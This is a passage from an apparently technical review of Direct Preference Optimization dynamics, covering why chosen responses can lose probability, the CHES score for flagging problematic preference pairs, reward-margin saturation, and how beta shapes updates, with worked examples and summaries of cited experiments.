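Shared text at the start of a response has a less predictable effect. Its gradient is the same in both responses, so it cancels in the update. It also adds equally to the inner product of the two responses' gradients and to both squared lengths, which raises the cosine without making the chosen response's probability more likely to fall. But the update at the differing token can still raise or lower the probability of the shared opening. The longer the opening is, the more easily a decrease in its probability can outweigh the gain at the differing token.

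Yuan and colleagues tested these ideas by training GPT-2 small with SFT and then DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the correct label and the rejected one gave the opposite label. When the responses were single words, the chosen one became more likely. When "sentiment" followed the label in both responses, the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when the label was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". In responses with shared text on both sides of the label, the cosine similarity between the gradients of "positive" and "negative" was negative, while for some of the shared tokens it was close to 1.

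However, the same experiment is evidence against using the gradient condition to classify pairs. In both datasets with shared endings, the probability of the chosen responses fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for a rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. Updates from other pairs, which the condition for a single pair leaves out, may also have contributed. The same sentence is chosen for a cheerful tweet and rejected for a gloomy one, so training lowers its probability on many other prompts.

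### How the hidden embedding can lower the chosen token

With a fixed hidden embedding, a one-token pair always raises the chosen token. Razin and colleagues analysed what changes when the hidden embedding can move as well. They treat it as a set of free parameters, ignoring how the rest of the network computes it, and assume very small steps. Let W_w and W_l be the unembeddings of the chosen and the rejected token, which are their rows in the output matrix. Let W̄ be the average of all tokens' unembeddings, weighted by their current probabilities. The chosen token's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

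⟨W_w − W̄, W_w − W_l⟩ + (1 − p_w + p_l)‖h‖².

The first term comes from the hidden embedding moving in the direction W_w − W_l. It is negative when this movement raises the chosen token's logit by less than it raises the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. The second term comes from training the output matrix. It is never negative, and it is the only term left when the hidden embedding stays fixed.

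In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens with two-dimensional unembeddings: "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.5). Their initial probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "No" is the chosen response and "Never" is the rejected one, so training moves the hidden embedding in the direction (1, 0) − (2, 0) = (−1, 0). A step of 0.5 lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5, lowers the logit of "Never" by 1 and raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5. The table compares this step with a larger one and with an update that changes only the output matrix.

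| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hidden embedding moves, step 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Hidden embedding moves, step 1 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Only output matrix changes, effective step size 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

When the hidden embedding moves, "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But both words lie on the same side of this small space, so moving the embedding away from "Never" also moves it away from "No" and towards "Yes". When only the output matrix changes, the update adjusts the rows for "No" and "Never" separately and does not change the logit of "Yes". Training a real network changes both the embedding and the matrix, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

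The example also shows that the direction of change can reverse. For very small steps, "No" gains slightly, reaching 0.604 at a step of about 0.14, because most of the probability lost early on comes from "Never". As "Yes" becomes more likely, it takes a growing share and "No" starts to fall. A check on the starting model alone could therefore miss a pair that causes problems later.

The geometry of real models allows this effect. For six pairs of tokens in three models, Razin and colleagues split W_w − W_l into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in every case. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16.

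### Training on one prompt at a time

Razin and colleagues ran one-prompt experiments that remove most of the complications of ordinary DPO. After one epoch of SFT on 1,000 prompts with single-token answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with β = 0.1. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, with different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step. In the remaining runs, any drop in the chosen token's probability therefore happened while the loss was improving. They also ran the experiment without the SFT stage.

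The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over runs. The last column lists notable tokens that gained probability in the runs with SFT and differ in meaning from the chosen token.

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Drop with SFT | Drop without SFT | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | None |
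| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | Maybe, No, Never |

With SFT, the drops ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. When the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, as in the example with "No" and "Never", tokens with a different meaning gained probability.

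In most runs, the chosen token's probability started low, rose quickly, and then lost some or nearly all of its gain, so these drops are not changes from the start of training to the end. In four of the six settings with SFT, the token was on average more likely after 100 steps than before training. In Llama-3-8B without SFT, the probability of "Sure" rose to 0.99, fell to almost zero as " certain" took over, and had recovered by step 100. A token that ends training more likely than it began would not count as displaced under the paper's definition, which compares the model before and after training.

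Some of the shifts in meaning were also brief or rare. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5 in the runs that preferred "No" to "Never", but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to " no", a variant of the chosen token. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top three gainers at step 5 in only one of the five remaining runs. The experiments show that DPO can lower the chosen token's probability and temporarily favour its opposite, even with a single prompt, but they are weaker evidence about how a model behaves once training is finished.

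### The CHES score

For responses with many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a score that requires no gradients. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score means that the probability of the chosen response should fall more. If ‖H_w‖² is 4, an inner product of 5 gives a score of 1, and an inner product of 3 gives a score of −1.

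The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The output matrix's share of ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is a sum over pairs of positions, in which the inner product of the two hidden embeddings is multiplied by the inner product of the two residuals. Razin and colleagues found that on average more than 69% of the residual inner products were positive across three models and two datasets, so they replaced them all with 1. CHES is therefore a rough version of the gradient condition for the output matrix alone. It also takes much less compute, since one forward pass over the dataset provides all the hidden embeddings.

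The simplification ignores which token comes next at each position. For two one-token responses to the same prompt, H_w and H_l are the same vector, so the score is always zero. CHES therefore gives "Yes" over "No" the same score as "No" over "Never". Someone working with very short answers would need to compare the unembeddings instead.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES, separately for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking: the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch and measured the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over three runs.

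On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by change in the likelihood of the chosen responses. Chosen responses became more likely in the subsets with low scores and much less likely in those with high scores. The harmful pairs could not be identified with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of each response. In almost every subset selected with these measures, the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose, and the few falls were small. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

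This is the best evidence so far that researchers can identify problematic pairs in advance, but each run had only 16 updates (512 pairs at a batch size of 32), so the test covers the early effect of a pair and not a full DPO run. The score also depends on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and low-scoring pairs a longer chosen one. Razin and colleagues did not include the difference in token count as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the result it would reproduce.

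They also define a length-normalised score, which replaces the sums of hidden embeddings with averages:

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ / (|y_w| · |y_l|) − ‖H_w‖² / |y_w|²,

where |y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the two responses. They used this version to filter pairs when training models to refuse unsafe requests, where a filter on the original score could have favoured pairs with long chosen responses.

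CHES does not indicate which responses will gain the lost probability. The theory gives a formula for any particular response, but the signs of its terms are hard to predict in general.

### Testing the rival explanations

Earlier work proposed several other causes: near-identical text, too little model capacity, too many training examples, and SFT on the chosen responses. The experiments show that some of these are not necessary for the chosen response's probability to fall, but most could still contribute.

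*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) linked the fall to pairs that differ by only a few edits. The single-token experiments show that the fall can also occur without near-identical text, since "Yes" and "No" share no tokens. Edit distance did not predict the fall on UltraFeedback, but this does not show that near-identical text is harmless. Most pairs in that dataset are separately written answers, so even those with the lowest edit distance may differ in many places. The sentiment experiment, where only one word differed, supports *Smaug*'s explanation for near-identical pairs. The problem is still likely when developers build pairs by making small corrections to a text, as is common in mathematics.

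According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues pointed to limited model capacity and the number of training examples as causes. But Llama-3-8B had the largest drop in the table, and a model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity to learn a one-token answer to one prompt. Capacity therefore cannot be the only cause. It is still unclear whether larger models are less affected on a full dataset, because none of these experiments varied model size while holding everything else constant.

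The number of examples is different, because there are good reasons to think that other pairs make the fall worse. Razin and colleagues derive how much a one-token pair on another prompt contributes to the change in the chosen token y_w. Its contribution is the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by that pair's update weight and by a coefficient. If the other pair prefers token a to token b, and neither is y_w, the coefficient is

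(probability of b on the first prompt) − (probability of a on the first prompt).

Suppose the chosen token for one prompt is "Yes", and a pair for another prompt prefers "Sure" to "Never". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Never" 0.01 on the first prompt, the coefficient is −0.19. Training on the other pair makes "Sure" more likely on both prompts, and some of that probability comes from "Yes", even though the two pairs do not contradict each other. The coefficient is more negative when the other pair rejects "Yes" itself. All the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive in the prompts that the researchers checked, so a negative coefficient did mean a downward push on the chosen token's probability.

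Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared one gradient step on a single preference pair with one step on a whole dataset. The step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, but hardly changed the probabilities of unrelated responses. The step on the whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one pair affect others.

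Their single-pair result can be reconciled with the one-prompt experiments, because those ran for 100 steps and the chosen token often rose before it fell. Together, the two studies suggest that training on a single pair can lower its chosen response over many steps, and that training on a full dataset can lower it in one step. Neither study measures how much of the fall in an ordinary run comes from a pair's own update and how much comes from updates on other pairs.

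Rafailov and colleagues base their explanation on an identity. The average change in log-probability, over responses sampled from the reference model, equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). For example, if the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61. The average change is −0.51, even though one response has become more likely.

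The identity forces the chosen responses down only if they are typical samples from the reference model, as they roughly are after SFT on them. With on-policy pairs, the chosen responses are instead the preferred half of the samples. The identity then fixes the average over chosen and rejected responses together, and it follows that

average change for chosen responses = (average Δ)/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

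If the average gap is 14, the chosen responses become less likely on average only if the KL divergence exceeds 7. This holds for new pairs from the same source, but it may not hold for the training pairs, which the model can fit more closely.

Razin and colleagues conclude from their runs without SFT that the chosen response can become less likely whether or not a model has gone through SFT. The runs do show this for falls during training, and they show no consistent effect of SFT, since the drop was larger with SFT in four of the six settings and smaller in the other two. But Rafailov and colleagues were explaining why chosen responses end up less likely than under the reference model. In the runs without SFT, the chosen token was on average more likely after 100 steps than at the start in five of the six settings. In the sixth, it was still among the tokens that gained the most probability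 in five of the seven remaining runs.

Longer responses provide better evidence that the chosen likelihood can fall without SFT. In the TL;DR runs by Yuan and colleagues, chosen summaries fell below their starting likelihood in models with general instruction tuning but no SFT on those summaries. Chosen responses in the high-CHES subsets also fell below their starting likelihood, and the description of that experiment mentions no SFT stage. SFT on the chosen responses may still make the fall larger or more likely, both through the KL identity and because it shrinks the chosen gradient. Separating these two effects would require running DPO from reference models with different amounts of SFT and measuring both gradients and likelihoods.

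## Reading the reward margin during training

The update weight βσ(−m) shrinks as the reward margin m grows, so DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model has already separated.

### How the brake works

| Reward margin m | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(−m) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| Loss | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| Training time to reach m from 0, relative to m = 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | 21 | 406 |

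*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that a pair's weight falls continuously as its margin grows. The weight never reaches zero, but at m = 7 it is about 1/550 of its starting value. Ren describes the effect as a learning rate that adapts to each pair.

The last row of the table uses a result from Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, who solved the equation for a pair that trains in isolation with very small steps. If the gradients g_w and g_l stay fixed, the margin follows

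m + e^m = 1 + β²‖g_w − g_l‖² · t,

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Once m is large, e^m dominates the left-hand side, so the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of training time.

For one pair and a small step, the brake changes how much a response's probability moves, but not whether it rises or falls. In the earlier example where both responses fell, moving the pair from m = 0 to m = 4 would make both falls about 28 times smaller. Over a longer run, the direction can reverse because the gradients change. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots the gradient term that governs the chosen response during a DPO run. The term started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen response's probability rose and then fell with it.

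Adam can offset much of the slowdown caused by shrinking pair weights. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so if the weights of all pairs shrink slowly together, the parameters keep moving at a similar pace. The relative weights of the pairs still matter, because Adam rescales the combined gradient, not each pair's contribution to it.

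### How the brake can change the direction for a whole dataset

One step widens a pair's gap Δ by C‖g_w − g_l‖², so a pair with similar gradients separates slowly and keeps most of its weight. For given gradient lengths, the gradient overlap that lowers the chosen response's probability also slows the decline in the pair's weight.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of distinct and similar pairs. The similar pairs lower the average chosen log-probability by 3 per unit of σ(−m). The table shows the net change for two possible contributions from the distinct pairs, in arbitrary units.

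| Contribution of distinct pairs | Net change when both groups have m = 0 | Net change when distinct pairs have m = 4 and similar pairs have m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| +4 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

In the first row, the downward movement more than doubles even though both groups now have smaller weights. In the second row, the movement reverses direction. The distinct pairs now contribute almost nothing, so they barely offset the similar ones.

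The margins of 4 and 0.5 are an extreme case. By the equation for an isolated pair, the two groups could have these margins at the same time only if ‖g_w − g_l‖² were about 50 times larger for the distinct pairs. A much smaller difference can also reverse the direction. With a ratio of 7 to 3, the similar pairs have a margin of about 1.2 when the distinct pairs reach 2, and the net change in the second row is −0.2.

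These figures follow from the gradient formula and invented contributions. They show that the reversal is possible, not that it happens in real runs. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who derive how N pairs that share parameters affect each other's gaps:

rate of change of Δ_j = (β/N) · sum over pairs i of σ(−m_i) · ⟨v_j, v_i⟩,

where v_i is the difference g_w − g_l for pair i. A pair's effect on its own gap becomes tiny once its margin is large. After that, pairs with small margins control most of its movement and can narrow its gap if their gradients point the other way.

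One set of experiments with Qwen3-8B varied the strength of the push on the rejected response and tracked 50 hard examples. The model ranked the two responses correctly in 97% of cases at half strength and 87% at three-quarter strength. With ordinary DPO, the figure ranged from 82% to 98% over three random seeds. There was no such drop on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, where accuracy was 100% at every strength above zero.

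This fits the idea that a few hard pairs can dominate late training, but the results vary widely between seeds, and the experiment measured ranking accuracy rather than the likelihood of chosen responses. A more direct test would start from a single checkpoint, take one step on the low-margin pairs and a separate step on the high-margin pairs, and compare the effects on all the chosen responses.

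The average margin can hide this kind of imbalance. In the example with margins of 4 and 0.5, the average is 2.25. If every pair had that margin, σ(−m) would be 0.095. The actual average of σ(−m) is 0.198, and 95% of it comes from the similar pairs. Someone monitoring a run therefore needs the distribution of margins, and preferably the change in chosen log-probability for pairs at each margin level.

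### Why the margin keeps growing

If every label in the data agrees, no finite margin m minimises the loss. The loss −log σ(m) falls whenever m rises, and its gradient never reaches zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability σ(m) reaches 1 only when m is infinite. A dataset with one label per pair gives the same loss as one in which every labelled preference is certain.

The ordinary DPO loss also uses only the direction of each preference, not its strength, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. A pair in which the annotator finds one answer slightly better enters the loss in the same way as a pair in which one answer is vastly better. A larger margin in the trained model may mean only that the two responses were easier to separate.

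Disagreement between labels creates a finite target. If a fraction ε of the labels for otherwise identical comparisons point the other way, the average loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, or

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

This gives a target margin of 2.2 when 10% of labels disagree and 1.4 when 20% do. The target holds only if the model cannot distinguish the reversed labels from the others. A large model that sees each pair several times may memorise the reversed labels, and its margins on the training data can then exceed the target.

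Xu and colleagues tested both predictions. They report the chosen response's current log-probability minus the rejected response's, which differs from Δ by a constant for each pair. In a DPO run with Qwen3-8B, this difference reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. With IPO, a related loss with a finite target, it fluctuated around the predicted value of 5. On six more models, it grew to between 204 and 629 under DPO and stayed near 5 under IPO.

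When the researchers reversed 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, the final difference under DPO fell from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts 29, 22 and 14. Multiplying these predictions by 4.4, a factor the researchers had fitted to the run without reversed labels, brings them close to the measured values. Label noise clearly limited the growth of the difference in these runs, and the formula gives roughly the right relative sizes, but an auditor cannot use it to predict the final margin of a new run.

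The equation for an isolated pair also cannot explain the size of the margins without noise. Unless the reference model's gap was very large, a log-probability difference of 1,540 at β = 0.1 means a reward margin of about 150. For an isolated pair, e^m grows roughly in proportion to training time, so the margin would never get that large in practice. Most of the growth must have come from updates on other pairs and from Adam's rescaling. The probability of a pair's rejected response may therefore keep falling even when a large margin has made that pair's own gradient small.

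### The 3D-properties argument

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that DPO gradually loses its ability to raise the likelihood of the chosen response. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, a degradation into only suppressing those responses, and a dispersion of probability onto responses outside the data. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) had already derived the central ratio in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*.

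The argument treats the loss as a function of the two response probabilities, π_w and π_l. Its derivatives are

with respect to π_w: −βσ(−m)/π_w

with respect to π_l: +βσ(−m)/π_l.

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, π_l, is larger in magnitude than the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, π_w, by a factor of π_w/π_l. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives the example of a model assigning 0.10 to the chosen response and 0.02 to the rejected one, which makes the derivative for the rejected response five times larger. As π_l approaches zero with β below 1, the derivative for the chosen response approaches zero and the one for the rejected response grows without limit. Yan and colleagues conclude that lowering the probability of the rejected response then dominates training.

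The conclusion does not follow for the updates, because training changes the parameters, not the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The factor of π_l therefore cancels the division by π_l, and likewise for π_w. This leaves the DPO gradient, in which both log-probability gradients have the weight βσ(−m).

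The table extends the *AdaDPO* example to a much rarer rejected response. It assumes one-token responses, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses the same probability.

| | π_w = 0.1, π_l = 0.02 | π_w = 0.1, π_l = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0.16 | 2.07 |
| Size of derivative for chosen probability | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Size of derivative for rejected probability | 2.3 | 110 million |
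| Size of derivative for either log-probability | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| Size of derivative for either token's logit | 0.046 | 0.011 |

The derivative with respect to the rejected probability grows almost 50 million times, but the gradient on the rejected token's logit falls to a quarter of its size. Yan and colleagues reach a similar result in an appendix to *3D-Properties*. They find that the gradients of individual tokens are on the same scale for both responses, and concede that DPO may not cause numerical instability at a single token. They maintain that the imbalance still matters over a whole response, where each token affects the ones after it, but they do not derive this effect. *Rethinking DPO* also warns that the 1/π_l factor leads to unbounded updates, but the same cancellation applies there.

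Their experiments support the observations more than the explanation. They trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. The derivative for the rejected responses became very large, as the argument predicts. But because this derivative is taken with respect to the probability, it would grow whenever the rejected responses became very unlikely, whether or not they dominated the updates. The researchers trained for up to 2,000 epochs and say the toy model exaggerates the effect.

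Yan and colleagues also expect the lost probability to disperse randomly over unseen responses, whereas Ren and Sutherland predict that the squeezing effect will concentrate it on outputs that were already likely. Ren and Sutherland's measurements of greedy-token likelihood fit the second prediction better.

The gradients from the two responses can still differ in size. *SynPO* (2025) measured gradients with respect to the parameters while training a video-captioning model, and found that the gradient from the rejected responses became larger than that from the chosen responses as training progressed. Both responses have the same update weight, so the difference must come from g_w and g_l. However, the residual for any one token has length at most √2, so this difference cannot make the push on that token's logits grow without limit.

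What survives of the argument is the gradient condition, which the ratio π_w/π_l does not measure.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly

A pair can have a positive reward margin while the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, if the reference model did so too. Let d be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The trained model ranks the two responses correctly only when the reward margin exceeds βd.

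| Lead of the rejected response under the reference model, d | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin needed at β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| σ(−m) when the ranking changes | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.00005 |

By the time the model begins to prefer the chosen response in a pair with a lead of 30, the update weight has fallen to less than a tenth of its starting value. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example, β is 1, the rejected response leads by 3 under the reference model, and training has cut the lead to 1. The margin is then 2 and σ(−m) is 0.119, although the model still ranks the pair incorrectly. At β = 0.1, the same pair would have a margin of 0.2 and σ(−m) would be 0.45. Premature satisfaction is therefore serious only when the lead is large compared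 with 1/β.

Such pairs are common. The researchers measured the starting gaps on UltraFeedback with three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the best of them, which had already been trained with another preference method, gave the rejected response a higher total log-probability in about 45% of the pairs. Some of these cases may reflect length, because a longer response usually has a lower total. But DPO uses the same totals, so the brake applies to these pairs whatever the reason.

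Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the weakening gradient can trap a model while it still prefers the rejected response. The gradient never vanishes and always pushes the reward margin up, so "trap" is too strong a word for what the loss does. But a run of limited length may well end before the ranking changes.

Yang and colleagues also show that this outcome can be optimal under the original KL-regularised objective. If the chosen response has a true reward advantage of 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal model raises that response's log-probability relative to the rejected one by 10. A rejected response that led by 15 under the reference model would still lead by 5. This is a reasonable compromise for a developer who wants the model to stay close to a trusted reference model, but one who wants it to rank every pair correctly would have to change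 the objective.

The share of pairs with m > 0 is not the share that the model ranks correctly. Calculating the second share requires comparing the model's current log-probabilities for the two responses, without subtracting the reference model's. According to Yuan, Yu and colleagues, earlier work found that ranking by reward margin and ranking by log-probability agreed on only about half of the pairs after DPO.

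### Large margins and capability

Logging the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses separately shows when both are falling, which can't be seen from the margin alone. For example, a margin of 1.4 can result from a reward of −1.2 for the chosen response and −2.6 for the rejected one.

A model can lose capability even when its reward margin comes almost entirely from rejected responses becoming less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 synthetic pairs about financial filings, with eight random seeds. The loss divided each response's log-probability by its length, used β = 0.5, and included an SFT term to keep the chosen responses likely. The margin grew to about 7, and at least 96% of it came from the falling likelihood of the rejected responses.

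The effect on capability differed sharply across three tasks. Accuracy at extracting fields from a filing hardly changed (97.5% to 97.0%), and accuracy at writing tool calls fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. On a routing task, where the model assigned each query one of five labels, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. The next table shows the routing task through training.

| Average margin | 0.75 | 1.09 | 3.12 | 5.13 | 6.73 |
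|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 81.6% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| Invalid labels | 0.1% | 0.7% | 19.6% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Valid but wrong labels | 14.8% | 17.7% | 21.7% | 24.1% | 25.8% |

Accuracy had fallen by 12 points by the time the margin reached 1, and most of the damage occurred between margins of about 1 and 3. The later recovery was partial. The model produced fewer invalid labels, but its choices among the valid ones kept getting worse.

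These values can't be used as a danger zone for other runs. The margins are per token, so a margin of 7 at β = 0.5 means a gap of 14 per token, or 1,400 for two responses of 100 tokens each. In ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, that gap would be a margin of 140. Numerical precision also affects the margin. When Yuan loaded the same trained weights onto an unquantised copy of the base model, the final margin was about 3 instead of 7.

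The study also cannot show that the margin caused the damage, because the margin and training time increased together and every run included the SFT term. That term had a constant weight of 0.5, while the DPO weight fell from 0.25 at the start to about 0.02 at a margin of 3, so the SFT term may have driven much of the later change. The log-probability of the correct routing answers fell by 1.47 per token even though the chosen training responses stayed about as likely as before, so stable chosen responses are not enough to show that other good answers have stayed likely.

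Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, compared final margins across training runs. For each of 13 values of β, Pollanen trained a fresh model for 200 steps and scored it on short tests of logic and other skills. With LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the margin and the logic score was −0.91, so runs with larger margins tended to have lower logic scores. With Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27 for logic, but −0.70 for following a format and −0.64 for handling negation.

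The correlation of −0.91 is limited evidence because the logic score averaged only three questions. LLaMA-2-7B's score also changed little across the sweep and stayed negative, meaning the model favoured the wrong answers throughout. The correlation can still be strong because it measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how much either one changes. Since β varied along with the margin, the result also does not show that a growing margin harms reasoning within a run. It is still a good reason not to select a model by its margin alone. Xu and colleagues likewise report a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition.

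In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of models that process both images and text, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO does not shrink its updates enough for "easy negatives", which are rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. They see this problem when σ(m) is between 0.8 and 0.99, which corresponds to margins of about 1.4 to 4.6. In this range, the update weight is still between 40% and 2% of its starting value.

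The problem is worse at the start of training, because the margin does not measure how unlikely a response is. An off-policy rejected response can have a tiny probability under the reference model and still start with m = 0 and the full starting weight. Squeezing depends on the current probabilities, so pushing down such a response can concentrate the distribution most at this stage, before a growing margin has reduced the weight.

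Zhang and colleagues therefore weakened the rejected term according to the rejected response's current log-probability per token. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, their method scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 71.8% for SFT. The full method also changed the SFT stage and relied mainly on rejected responses sampled from the model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of weakening the rejected term. An auditor can find easy negatives in a run by recording the rejected response's log-probability per token alongside the reward margin, starting before the first update.

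## Choosing beta

In the objective from which DPO is derived, the coefficient β sets how strongly KL divergence from the reference model is penalised. In the DPO loss, β multiplies every gradient and determines how far the gap Δ can grow before a pair saturates, meaning that its update weight becomes negligible. Raising β to keep the model close to its reference therefore also changes the speed of training.

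### The target gap

Under the objective, the ideal gap Δ between two responses is their true reward difference divided by β. If people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of 1, since σ(1) is about 0.73. The ideal Δ is then 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. For two 100-token responses, the log-probabilities must move apart by an average of 0.1 per token in the first case and 1 per token in the second.

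The target also affects how far the chosen response's log-probability can fall. In the earlier example where both responses became less likely, it fell by 1 for every 3 that the gap grew. If that proportion held throughout training, it would fall by 3.3 by the time the gap reached 10, and by 33 by the time the gap reached 100. A larger β can therefore limit the fall without reversing it.

These targets assume a fixed scale for the rewards. Kruzhilov separates the weight on the KL penalty, λ, from the noise in people's judgements, s, and shows that the β in the loss equals λ/s. Setting λ = 0.1 and s = 1 gives the same loss as λ = 0.05 and s = 0.5, so preference data alone cannot determine λ or s.

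With most preference datasets, no finite gap minimises the loss, so in practice β affects the final gap mainly through the size of the updates and how soon they shrink.

### Why the loss does not enforce the KL penalty

In the objective, the KL penalty rises if the model starts to favour an unlabelled answer, because that answer appears among the model's own samples. Offline DPO never samples from the model, and Kruzhilov notes that its loss has no explicit KL term and controls divergence only through the preference likelihood and β.

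In this example, the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.20 each, and all other answers count as a single response.

| | Reference model | Others unchanged | Others gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.020 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| All other answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| Gap Δ | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

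The two trained models have the same DPO loss at every value of β, although one has diverged about five times as far from the reference model as the other. An explicit KL penalty would favour the model that diverged less. Raising β in DPO would not, although it usually limits drift because the loss on the pair saturates at a smaller log-ratio gap.

Online DPO partly addresses this problem. It repeatedly samples new pairs from the current model and has a judge label them, so a response that has gained a lot of probability is likely to appear in a later pair. The loss still compares only two responses at a time, and the correction depends on the judge preferring the better one.

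### How beta changes the update weight

The update weight βσ(−βΔ) contains β twice. The table shows its value at different gaps.

| Gap Δ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0049 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.00067 | practically 0 |

At the start of training, a pair has 50 times more weight at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.01. Once the gap reaches 10, the weight at β = 0.5 has fallen below the weight at β = 0.01. A small β therefore gives weaker updates at first but sustains them for longer, which allows large shifts in log-probability.

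The value of beta that moves the model furthest depends on how long training lasts. Xu and colleagues derived an equation for an isolated preference pair that gives the gap after a given amount of training, measured here as the number of steps times the learning rate times ‖g_w − g_l‖².

| Amount of training | Δ at β = 0.01 | Δ at β = 0.1 | Δ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.9 |
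| 1,000 | 4.9 | 22 | 11 |
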